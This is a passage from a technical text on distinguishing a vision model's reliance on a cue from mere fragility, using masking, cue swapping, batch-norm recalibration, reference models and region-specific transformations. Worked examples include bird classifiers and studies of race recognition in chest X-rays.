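A model's wrong answers can reveal fragility. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out squares of 16 by 16 pixels in ImageNet photographs. With half of the squares blacked out, ResNet-50's predictions shifted toward a few unrelated labels, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". It labeled a partly covered flatworm a crossword puzzle. Hiding part of a worm doesn't make the rest look like a crossword puzzle, so the network was responding to the black squares.

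Jain and colleagues call this missingness bias. It also appeared with other fill colors and, less strongly, with blurred squares. ResNet-50's predictions changed quickly even when the researchers removed the least important regions first. This is weaker evidence than the crosswords, because the ranking came from a ResNet-50 heatmap and may have been inaccurate.

A vision transformer (ViT) doesn't need a complete grid of patches, so a tester can delete part of an image more cleanly by leaving out its patches. A small ViT tested this way mostly kept its answer or gave a related one. When Jain and colleagues retrained a ResNet and a ViT with half the patches missing, the ResNet became much more stable and the ViT hardly changed. A tester can therefore use the original ViT and avoid the problem of testing a retrained substitute. However, the method can only remove regions of an image, so it can't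 remove a bird's color alone.

Blacking out patches can mislead a ViT too. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a brain scan that a ViT correctly labels "tumor". The answer changes to "healthy" when they mask irrelevant parts of the scan, although the tumor is still visible. Like Jain and colleagues, they measure the bias by comparing how often the network gives each answer before and after masking:

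$$\text{bias} = \sum_c q_c \ln\frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

Here $p_c$ is the share of ordinary images that the network assigns to class $c$, and $q_c$ is the share of masked ones. If a network labels half of the ordinary scans "healthy" but 90% of the masked ones, the bias is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. The bias is zero when the proportions stay the same, even if many answers are wrong. For example, a network that gave "tumor" and "healthy" equally often on ordinary scans would score zero if it swapped the two labels on every masked scan.

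A bird classifier that labels most gray photographs "crow" may rely on color to rule out crows, as suggested earlier, or it may default to that label for unfamiliar images. Distinguishing between these explanations requires a control.

### A control of equal size

One control is to change the pictures by the same amount while preserving the cue. Suppose converting the bird photographs to gray changes their pixel values by an average of 20 levels out of 255, and accuracy falls to 60%. The tester then adds soft shadows and highlights to the color originals, scaled so that the average change is also 20. These change all three channels of a pixel equally, which preserves the differences between channels. If accuracy on the shaded pictures is 86%, the size of the change can't explain the fall to 60% on the gray ones. If it is 62%, the gray result is poor evidence that the model relies on color.

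*How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) uses the same idea. It deletes an equal amount of content at random as a control for deleting selected content. It also regenerates the input after a deletion, so that the detector doesn't have to process an input with a hole in it.

Pictures at the same distance from the originals aren't necessarily equally unusual, though. The scattered pixels and the rectangle in the bird photographs covered the same area, and the histogram distances in the section on color didn't predict where networks would lose the most accuracy. A good result on the control is reassuring only if the control pictures look about as unusual as the gray ones.

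Permuting the color channels makes images look very unfamiliar but keeps all their information. If the bird classifier still scored 85% on permuted images, it would not need the birds' normal colors, and unfamiliar colors alone would not lower its accuracy. The drop to 60% on gray images would then have to come from the loss of color boundaries or from some effect specific to gray. A low score would be harder to interpret, because the permutation described earlier turns a yellow goldfinch magenta, which is both unfamiliar and wrong for the species. No species in the set is magenta, so we couldn't tell from the errors which color the classifier was following.

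### Swapping the cue

Exchanging cues between classes is more informative. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) did this with backgrounds in *Noise or Signal*. They sorted ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes, such as "bird" and "insect", cut out the objects with software and pasted them onto other backgrounds. The new background came from another picture of the same class in one version and from a randomly chosen class in the other. Both versions have the same rough cutout edges, so the difference in accuracy between them should reflect the background's content. The table shows accuracy in percent for two ResNet-50 networks.

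| Training | Original | Background from same class | Background from random class |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of ImageNet | 96.2 | 82.3 | 76.3 |
| The nine classes only | 96.3 | 89.9 | 75.6 |

The middle column shows that the two networks lost accuracy for different reasons, although their total losses were almost identical, at 20 and 21 points. The first lost 14 points to the cutting and pasting and six to the wrong background, while the second lost six to the cutting and pasting and 14 to the background. A separate test also suggests that the second network relies more on backgrounds. When pieces of background covered the object, it was right 43.6% of the time, compared with 17.8% for the first network and 11% for guessing.

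Swapping backgrounds doesn't separate reliance from fragility perfectly. The software sometimes cuts off part of an object, which has nothing to do with unfamiliarity. A background from the wrong class also adds misleading evidence, so it may hurt accuracy more than removing the background would. Still, the model's wrong answers can match the background's class, which fragility alone would not explain. With one insect background, a ResNet-50 classified 52% of non-insect objects as insects. Xiao and colleagues had searched for the most misleading backgrounds, though, and most have a much smaller effect.

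A similar test could apply to the bird classifier. Software replaces each bird's colors with those of another bird, once from the same species and once from a different species chosen at random. Suppose accuracy is 85% with colors from the same species and 50% with colors from a different one. Recoloring alone then lowers accuracy by five points, and wrong colors lower it by another 35. Suppose also that in 36 of every 50 errors with the wrong colors, the classifier picks the species that supplied them. If the errors were spread evenly over the 19 wrong species, it would do so in only two or three. These results would clearly show that the classifier uses color. But the 35 points don't estimate how much accuracy it would lose on gray images, because wrong colors also mislead it.

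### Impossible combinations

Swapping cues produces images of birds that don't exist, and shuffling tabular data causes a similar problem. A popular way to measure a feature's importance is to shuffle its values between rows and see how much worse a fixed model predicts. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Giles Hooker and Mentch, 2019) points out that in a medical table this creates pregnant men as often as pregnant women. The model has no data on such cases, so it has to extrapolate. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) gives the example of retired children and proposes restricting the shuffle to keep the data more plausible.

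Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, distinguish two ways to treat a feature as missing. The first replaces it with a reference value regardless of the other features, and the second averages over the values it takes in real data when the other features are as observed. The two agree only if the features are independent, which shape and color in birds are not. The second method keeps the pictures realistic, but it can fail to show whether the network relies on a feature. Nearly every bird shaped like a flamingo is pink, so a realistic replacement for a flamingo's color is also pink, and the prediction stays the same however much the network relies on color. To separate cues that always occur together, a tester has to accept some unrealistic pictures and control for their strangeness.

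### Adjusting the network without new weights

Some fragility has a specific cause that a tester can correct. Many CNNs use batch normalization, which rescales the responses $z$ of each channel inside the network:

$$\hat{z} = \frac{z - \mu}{\sigma}$$

The mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ used for normalization come from the training images. Suppose a channel responds to yellow and, more weakly, to streaked feathers, and its responses to the training images have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. On gray photographs, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.5. Normalizing with the training values puts typical responses between −1.75 and −1.25, so later layers receive nearly the same extreme signal for every bird. Measuring $\mu$ and $\sigma$ on gray photographs instead brings typical values back to between −1 and 1. This requires no labels and doesn't change the learned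 weights.

Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, applied the correction to ImageNet pictures with noise, blur and other damage. ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 39.2% to 50.7%, which is nearly a third of what it had lost compared with clean pictures. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, reached 48.7% with statistics from only 32 pictures. For small samples, Schneider and colleagues blend the old and new values:

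$$\bar{\mu} = \frac{N}{N+n}\,\mu_{\text{old}} + \frac{n}{N+n}\,\mu_{\text{new}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of new pictures, and $N$ sets how much weight the old statistics get. With $N = 16$ and $n = 32$, the new mean gets two-thirds of the weight.

In the bird example, the tester could combine this correction with tests at several levels of color removal. The invented figures below give accuracy in percent as the color fades.

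| Color left | Original statistics | New statistics |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90 | 90 |
| 50% | 87 | 89 |
| 25% | 79 | 87 |
| 0% | 60 | 71 |

The first row checks that measuring the statistics again does no harm by itself. At 25%, a goldfinch is still faintly yellow, and the correction recovers most of the lost accuracy, so most of that loss was due to fragility. Between 25% and 0%, the last differences in hue disappear and accuracy falls by 16 points even with new statistics, as one would expect if the classifier needed those differences. The test could also be extended to colors stronger than normal. Those images keep their differences in hue as long as no channel reaches its limit, so a drop in accuracy there would point to fragility.

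The correction recovers 11 of the 30 points lost on gray images, and at least six of the 30 reflect reliance on color. The remaining 13 could reflect either reliance or fragility. The swap test makes reliance more plausible for those 13 but doesn't establish it.

The 11 points may overstate fragility, because part of the recovery may come from a cue that the network barely used before. In the channel above, the new statistics stretch the small differences caused by streaks until they are as large as the differences that yellow used to cause. The test can also understate fragility, because the correction repairs only shifts in means and spreads, and a network may be fragile in other ways. Schneider and colleagues found no gain from the correction for two large networks pretrained on 3.5 billion images. Networks without batch normalization, including standard vision transformers, have no such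 statistics to replace.

Sridhar and colleagues use only a network's outputs. They leave the network unchanged and fit a linear correction to its class scores, so that its predictions for masked inputs match those for the complete inputs. For 20 bird species, the correction has 420 adjustable numbers. On eight medical datasets of images, text and tables, it often reduced missingness bias at least as much as retraining did. They conclude that the bias is often superficial. If the correction recovered much of the accuracy lost on gray birds, that would show that the scores still contained the right information in distorted form. But the correction can also learn new rules, for example that a gray bird with a high score for "siskin" and a middling one for "sparrow" is usually a goldfinch. The method falls between correcting the statistics and retraining the network.

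### Reference models

A tester can also run the same transformation on networks whose reliance is known. One kind has a planted cue, as in the heatmap studies described earlier. For the bird test, the cue could be a tint that is the only clue to the label. This network should do no better than guessing on gray pictures. If it does better, the tints probably differ in brightness, so the gray pictures still contain the cue the test was supposed to remove.

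The other kind has learned to ignore the cue. Xiao and colleagues trained a network on objects with random backgrounds, so that the background didn't predict the object's class. Its accuracy varied by at most 3.8 points across five test sets with the same objects and different backgrounds, and it scored only 15% on backgrounds alone. The edited pictures therefore contained enough information for recognition. An ordinary network's losses could still be due to the cutouts' rough edges rather than the backgrounds, because this network had seen such edges in training.

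In the bird example, the tester could train a network on photographs with randomly exchanged colors. Suppose it scores 86% in color and 81% in gray. It can't have learned which colors belong to which species, so its five-point loss must come from something else, such as edges between colors that vanish in gray. The ordinary classifier may lose about as much for the same reasons, or more because it has seen less variety. Singh and colleagues trained networks on images with permuted colors, tested them on gray images, and found that learning to ignore one change doesn't always help with another.

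### When accuracy stays high

The opposite error is to see no drop in accuracy and conclude that the model doesn't use the cue. The model may have relied on a second cue instead, as in the toy classifier that needed either texture or outline. Hooker and colleagues warn that ROAR has this weakness too, because accuracy may not fall until every copy of the information is gone. They recommend deleting increasing shares of the image and looking for a sudden drop.

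When cues are correlated, a test can overstate or understate how much a model relies on them. Hooker and Mentch simulated data from a known formula with ten features, two of them strongly correlated. When they shuffled one feature at a time without retraining, neural networks and random forests appeared to rely more on the correlated pair than on other features with equal weight in the formula. When they trained a new model after each shuffle, the pair appeared less important than its weight implied, because each feature could stand in for the other. They call this the compensation effect. Their most reliable check is to remove both features together and retrain.

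The same check works on a fixed image classifier. Suppose that turning the birds gray lowers its accuracy by two points, smoothing away their markings lowers it by three, and doing both lowers it by 40. If the cues contributed separately, the combined loss would be about five points. The extra 35 points suggest that either cue alone was enough for the classifier to recognize the birds. This gap could also occur because smooth gray birds look far stranger than birds with only one change, so the combination needs its own control, such as two changes of similar size that leave both cues intact.

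Augmentation can also hide the use of a cue. Suppose the training recipe turned a fifth of the bird photographs gray. The classifier may have learned to go by color when there is color and by markings when there isn't. If so, it would score nearly as well on gray photographs as on color ones, and its reliance on color would look close to zero in a suppression test. In the swap test, however, its answers would still follow the colors. A camera with a yellow cast could then cause the classifier to label sparrows as goldfinches, a risk that the suppression test would have missed.

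## Using transformations and heatmaps together

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) found that neural networks can tell a patient's race from an X-ray, which radiologists widely believe is almost impossible. They used both transformations and heatmaps to look for the cue the networks relied on. They treated race as a social category and used the race that patients reported. On MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays, a ResNet-34 trained to recognize Asian, Black and White patients reached an AUROC of 0.98, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored about 0.95 on X-rays from a different hospital.

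The obvious explanations didn't account for this. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUROC of 0.55, diagnoses with at most 0.61, and age, sex, diagnoses and body size together with 0.65. Most of the information had to come from something else in the images.

### Filters, patches and covered regions

For each test, the table shows whether the team trained a new network on altered images or gave altered images to a network trained on normal ones. The figures for noise, blur and heatmaps come from the published study, and the other results for altered images come from its preprint, *Reading Race*, by Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021). The ranges cover different racial groups, frequency bands or parts of the image.

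| Change to the X-rays | Network | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None (DenseNet-121, a CNN) | – | 0.94 |
| One narrow frequency band kept | Retrained | 0.75–0.87 |
| One narrow frequency band removed | Retrained | 0.90–0.91 |
| Resolution of 160 by 160 pixels | Retrained | 0.95–0.96 |
| Resolution of 4 by 4 pixels | Retrained | 0.63–0.66 |
| One of nine squares blacked out | Retrained | 0.90–0.91 |
| One of nine squares kept and enlarged | Retrained | 0.60–0.88 |
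| Random noise | Fixed | 0.74–0.80 |
| Gaussian blur | Fixed | 0.64–0.72 |
| Region marked by the heatmap covered | Fixed | 0.67 or more |
| Lungs removed | Fixed | 0.85–0.87 |
| Only the lungs kept | Fixed | 0.68–0.74 |

As described earlier, the filters applied a circular mask to the Fourier transform. Low-pass filtering barely reduced performance until the circle was only about 10 entries wide, which keeps gratings of up to 5 cycles per image. (The preprint also describes this number as a radius, in which case the limit would be 10 cycles.) With high-pass filtering, performance stayed high even when the filter removed a circle 100 entries wide. At that point the researchers, some of them radiologists, could no longer tell that the images were X-rays.

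Band-pass filters gave similar results. Networks each trained on one of six narrow frequency bands scored 0.86, 0.86, 0.87, 0.85, 0.84 and 0.75, from the coarsest band to the finest. Networks trained on images with one of these bands removed by a notch filter scored 0.90 or 0.91. Each band therefore contained a good deal of information about race, but a newly trained network didn't need any particular band to predict it.

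The same was true of most parts of the image. The published study concludes that one-ninth of an X-ray usually gave almost the same performance as the whole image. That conclusion fits the top row of squares, which scored 0.87 or 0.88, but not the middle row (0.81 or 0.82) or the bottom row (0.60 to 0.75).

The result for 4 by 4 pixels, which looks the most surprising, may not require a hidden cue. Such an image has just 16 gray values, but they could well reveal a patient's build, and the scores are close to the 0.65 that age, sex, diagnoses and body size gave on another collection.

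The researchers also made Grad-CAM heatmaps, and radiologists who reviewed a sample found that no part of the body stood out consistently. The researchers then drew the smallest rectangle that contained all the marked pixels in each X-ray, covered it, and ran the original network again. The AUROC stayed at 0.67 or above, so the covered region did not contain all the evidence.

However, 0.67 is also far below 0.94. The marked regions may have contained much of the evidence, or the blank rectangles may have disturbed the network, as black squares did in the experiments that produced "crossword puzzle" and "maze". A rectangle can also cover a lot of unmarked tissue if the heatmap has two bright spots far apart. Covering a rectangle of the same size elsewhere in the image would help distinguish between these explanations.

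### What the tests excluded

The tests make several simple explanations unlikely. Blacking out the corner of the X-ray where technicians place a metal marker did not lower the score sharply, so the networks probably did not need the marker. Dense bone does not fully explain the results, because a network trained on images with the brightest pixels capped at 60% still scored 0.96 for Black patients, although some bone may have remained visible. No single frequency band or square was essential.

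But each of these tests removed one thing and then trained a new network, which could learn to use whatever was left, so a corner marker could still have been one of several cues. Gichoya and colleagues concluded that they could not isolate the responsible features by location, frequency or anatomy.

As with other retraining tests, these scores show where information about race is available, not what the original network used. For example, retrained networks still performed well on strongly low-pass-filtered images, but the original network's score fell to between 0.64 and 0.72 on blurred images. The original network may have relied on fine detail that the retrained networks didn't need, or the blurred X-rays may have been unlike its training images. The two filters also weren't matched in strength.

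These networks also differ from the ones hospitals use, which predict diseases, not race. In the preprint, a new final layer was trained to predict race from the features of a frozen disease-detection network. It reached an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.86, depending on the group. A disease classifier can evidently contain information about race without being trained to predict it, but the experiment did not test whether the classifier's diagnoses depended on that information.

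### Brightness, camera settings and diagnoses

In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) reduced each X-ray to the number of pixels at each gray value. Models trained on these counts predicted race with AUROCs of up to about 0.75. (The paper's headline figure is 0.77, but accuracy and AUROC seem to be swapped in that row of its results.) The counts contain no information about location, so no heatmap could point to them. They may still reflect body size, because a larger body changes how much of the image is dark.

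*The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) reports that Lotter (2024) found that X-ray recording parameters also contribute greatly to race recognition. One such parameter is the view position, the direction from which the machine images the chest. This finding weakens an argument in the 2022 study, which noted that all patients in two of its collections went through the same hospital procedures, presumably regardless of race. Even within one hospital, a patient's condition can determine which view the staff take, and conditions can differ between racial groups.

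Recording settings are unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. Burns and colleagues limited one test to a single model of X-ray machine, one voltage and a narrow range of exposures, and a network given the full images still reached 0.99. They did not control for view position.

Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024, *Drop the shortcuts*) tried to make race harder to recognize by training disease classifiers on X-rays they had rotated, sheared, shrunk and distorted as if through a fisheye lens. The classifiers' features then contained less information about race, age and sex, and the differences in error rate between racial groups shrank by 5.45%. This is consistent with the original classifiers having used race as a shortcut, but it doesn't establish that they did, because such strong augmentation changes much else about what a network learns.

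Sutariya and Petersen compared three ways of preparing X-rays: masking everything outside the lungs, cropping to a box around them, and evening out local contrast. They trained disease classifiers on MIMIC-CXR with each method, then tried to predict race from the frozen features.

| Preparation | Race, same hospital | Race, other hospital | Disease, other hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.639 | 0.623 | 0.742 |
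| Masking | 0.630 | 0.566 | 0.696 |
| Cropping | 0.641 | 0.593 | 0.738 |
| Contrast equalization | 0.642 | 0.624 | 0.738 |

They recommend cropping because it reduced race recognition at the second hospital and lowered diagnostic performance only slightly. But cropping did not change race recognition at the first hospital, so it may mainly have made the race predictions transfer less well. The gap in diagnostic performance between racial groups narrowed at the second hospital (from 0.078 to 0.068) but widened slightly at the first. Masking lowered diagnostic performance the most, and it adds abrupt edges that a network could use as a new cue.

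*Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of whether diagnoses depend on race. The team took features from six frozen networks and removed the part that a linear formula could predict from race. For two groups, this roughly means shifting the features so that their averages match across groups. The team then trained a new linear classifier on the adjusted features to detect ten findings, such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart, and measured how much worse it did.

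Race was easy to predict from the original features, with an average AUROC of 0.83, but removing information about it lowered performance on the findings by only 0.0015. Heart failure was harder to predict, with an AUROC of 0.774, but removing information about it lowered performance by 0.018, about 12 times as much. The classifiers depended more on characteristics correlated with the findings than on those that were easy to predict.

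This result doesn't rule out that hospital systems use race. A nonlinear network could still predict race from the adjusted features with an AUROC of 0.91. The classifier was also retrained after the removal, so it could have compensated with related features. And many systems in use fine-tune the whole network instead of freezing it. Even so, the result is a good reason not to assume that a model uses information just because its features contain it.

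Weak dependence on race also does not mean that a model performs equally well across racial groups. In the same study, diagnostic AUROC differed by an average of 0.071 between the best-served and worst-served racial groups, and removing race only changed the gap to 0.070. A hospital therefore has to measure performance for each group directly, whatever a test of reliance shows.

### What each tool catches

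The race studies involved cues that are hard to identify with heatmaps. Other cues are easier to identify this way, so the best tool depends on what the model might be using.

| Cue | Heatmap | Transformation | Needed beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local mark, such as a hospital tag | Often finds it, but may also highlight a mark the model ignores | Adding or erasing it measures its effect; misses marks nobody has noticed | For a heatmap, images with the mark; for a transformation, the mark itself |
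| Background | Can show evidence outside the object, but may miss a diffuse cue such as blur | Swapping backgrounds measures their effect; cutouts leave rough edges | The object's outline |
| Object texture | Highlights the object, as it would for shape or color | Smoothing weakens texture; it also softens faint outlines | The scale and contrast of the texture |
| Global color | Has no particular place to highlight | Gray or recolored images reveal dependence; gray can erase edges | Color changes used in training |
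| Compression trace | Rarely gives a recognizable pattern | Recompression can reveal the cue; it also erases other fine detail | How each class of images was stored and resized |
| Fine frequency pattern | Usually too coarse, or confuses the pattern with edges | Filters or noise can find the band; edges and textures share it | A likely band, or time to test many |

A heatmap's main advantage is that someone can use it without knowing what to look for. *Mask of truth* (Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues, 2024) used heatmaps to show that a network for detecting enlarged hearts was using pacemakers as well as the heart. A pacemaker doesn't enlarge the heart, but many patients with heart disease have one. Someone who hadn't thought of pacemakers would not have designed a transformation to erase them.

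Results from transformation tests also tend to be averages, which can hide a large effect on a small group. If only 3% of patients have a pacemaker, erasing it will barely change overall accuracy even if the model relies on it, but a heatmap for one of those patients could reveal that reliance.

Transforming the whole image also doesn't show where the cue is. If a bird classifier fails on gray photographs, it could have been relying on the color of the feathers or of the leaves behind them. Most transformations disturb several cues at once, as earlier examples showed.

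### Masking the lungs

Sourget and colleagues combined heatmaps with tests that kept or removed one region of the image. They trained networks to detect five conditions in chest X-rays, using the full images, images with only the lungs, or images without the lungs. For the last two, they masked the images either along the lungs' outline or with a rectangular box, which hides the lungs' shape. They then tested every network on all five versions of the images.

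Networks trained on full images did better when the lungs were missing than when only the lungs remained. Some of this is reasonable, because the heart lies outside the lung mask and fluid can collect around the lungs. But a radiology resident who looked at images without lungs found the condition in only 2 of 35 cases. The networks probably used features that a doctor would not consider relevant.

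The heatmaps explained only some of these results. For images without lungs, they highlighted places near the edge of the X-ray where the researchers saw nothing to explain the predictions. Sourget and colleagues note that their heatmap method explains one image at a time and may miss cues such as noise from a particular scanner.

Their work on glaucoma, an eye disease, shows that a heatmap can highlight the right place even when the network is using the wrong feature of it. Doctors compare the size of the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, with the size of a hollow inside it. The size of the disc alone is not a sign of the disease. The heatmaps correctly highlighted the disc. But when the researchers slightly enlarged the visible area around the disc in glaucoma images only, the AUROC of a network trained on images of the disc rose to 1.0, so the network was evidently sensitive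 to the size of that area. The heatmaps alone could not have shown whether the network was relying on that size or properly comparing the disc with the hollow.

### Changing one property in one region

Masking removes everything in a region at once. To find out which property matters there, a tester can use the heatmap to choose a region and then change just one property inside or outside it. If $x$ is the original image, $T(x)$ is the transformed one and $M$ is a mask, the partly transformed image is

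$$x' = M\,T(x) + (1-M)\,x$$

The mask $M$ is 1 inside the region and 0 outside. Replacing $M$ with $1-M$ changes everything except the region. A mask that falls gradually from 1 to 0 avoids a hard border. Where the mask is 0.5, grayscale conversion changes a yellow pixel of (240, 200, 40), whose gray value is 194, to (217, 197, 117).

The procedure has five steps:

1. Make heatmaps for many images, including some that the model got wrong, and look for regions that recur.
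2. Draw each region with a margin, because a Grad-CAM cell is 32 pixels wide. If the region is an object, segmentation software can give a more accurate outline.
3. Choose a property that might matter there, such as color or fine texture, and write down the expected result.
4. Run the fixed model on the original images and on versions with the property changed inside the region, outside it and everywhere.
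5. Repeat the test with a region of the same size and shape elsewhere in the image, and with a different property in the original region.

The bird classifier from the previous section correctly classified 90% of color photographs and 60% of gray ones. Suppose its heatmaps highlight the birds, and the tester turns only the birds gray, then only the backgrounds. These figures, like the earlier ones, are invented and give accuracy in percent.

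| | Background in color | Background gray |
|---|---|---|
| Bird in color | 90 | 87 |
| Bird gray | 66 | 60 |

The model loses 24 points when only the bird is turned gray and three when only the background is. It loses 30 points when both are gray, three more than the two separate losses combined, so background color seems to help slightly more when the bird's color is missing.

A gray bird in a colored scene looks odd, and its outline may stand out, so the tester instead turns a bird-shaped piece of the background gray. If accuracy is 88%, a gray patch of that size and shape does little harm by itself. Smoothing the fine texture of the bird's feathers while keeping their color might give 84%. These results would make color a better explanation than texture, as long as the smoothing was strong enough for a fair comparison.

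Other results would lead to different conclusions:

| Bird gray | Background gray | Both gray | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 68 | 60 | The useful color is mostly in the background, and the heatmap missed it |
| 87 | 86 | 60 | Color in either region is enough |
| 50 | 86 | 60 | The mixture of gray and color is itself a problem |

The second row could describe a model that detects a color cast over the whole photograph, so neither region would seem important when tested alone. In the third row, a fully gray photograph gives better results than a gray bird in color surroundings. The loss of color alone can't explain that, so the tester would need to try a softer mask or a different transformation before drawing a conclusion.

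The four predictions for a single photograph are also useful. If the classifier predicts "goldfinch" for the original and for the version with a gray background, but "siskin" whenever the bird is gray, then making the bird gray changed the prediction for that photograph.

A tester could apply the same approach to the X-ray networks. Burns and colleagues found that gray-value counts alone contain information about race, so the tester could adjust the gray values to a common distribution only inside the lungs, only outside them, and in both regions. If a fixed network's AUROC for race fell only when both regions changed, overall brightness would be a plausible cue. The tester would still need a control that changes the images by the same amount without matching their gray values.
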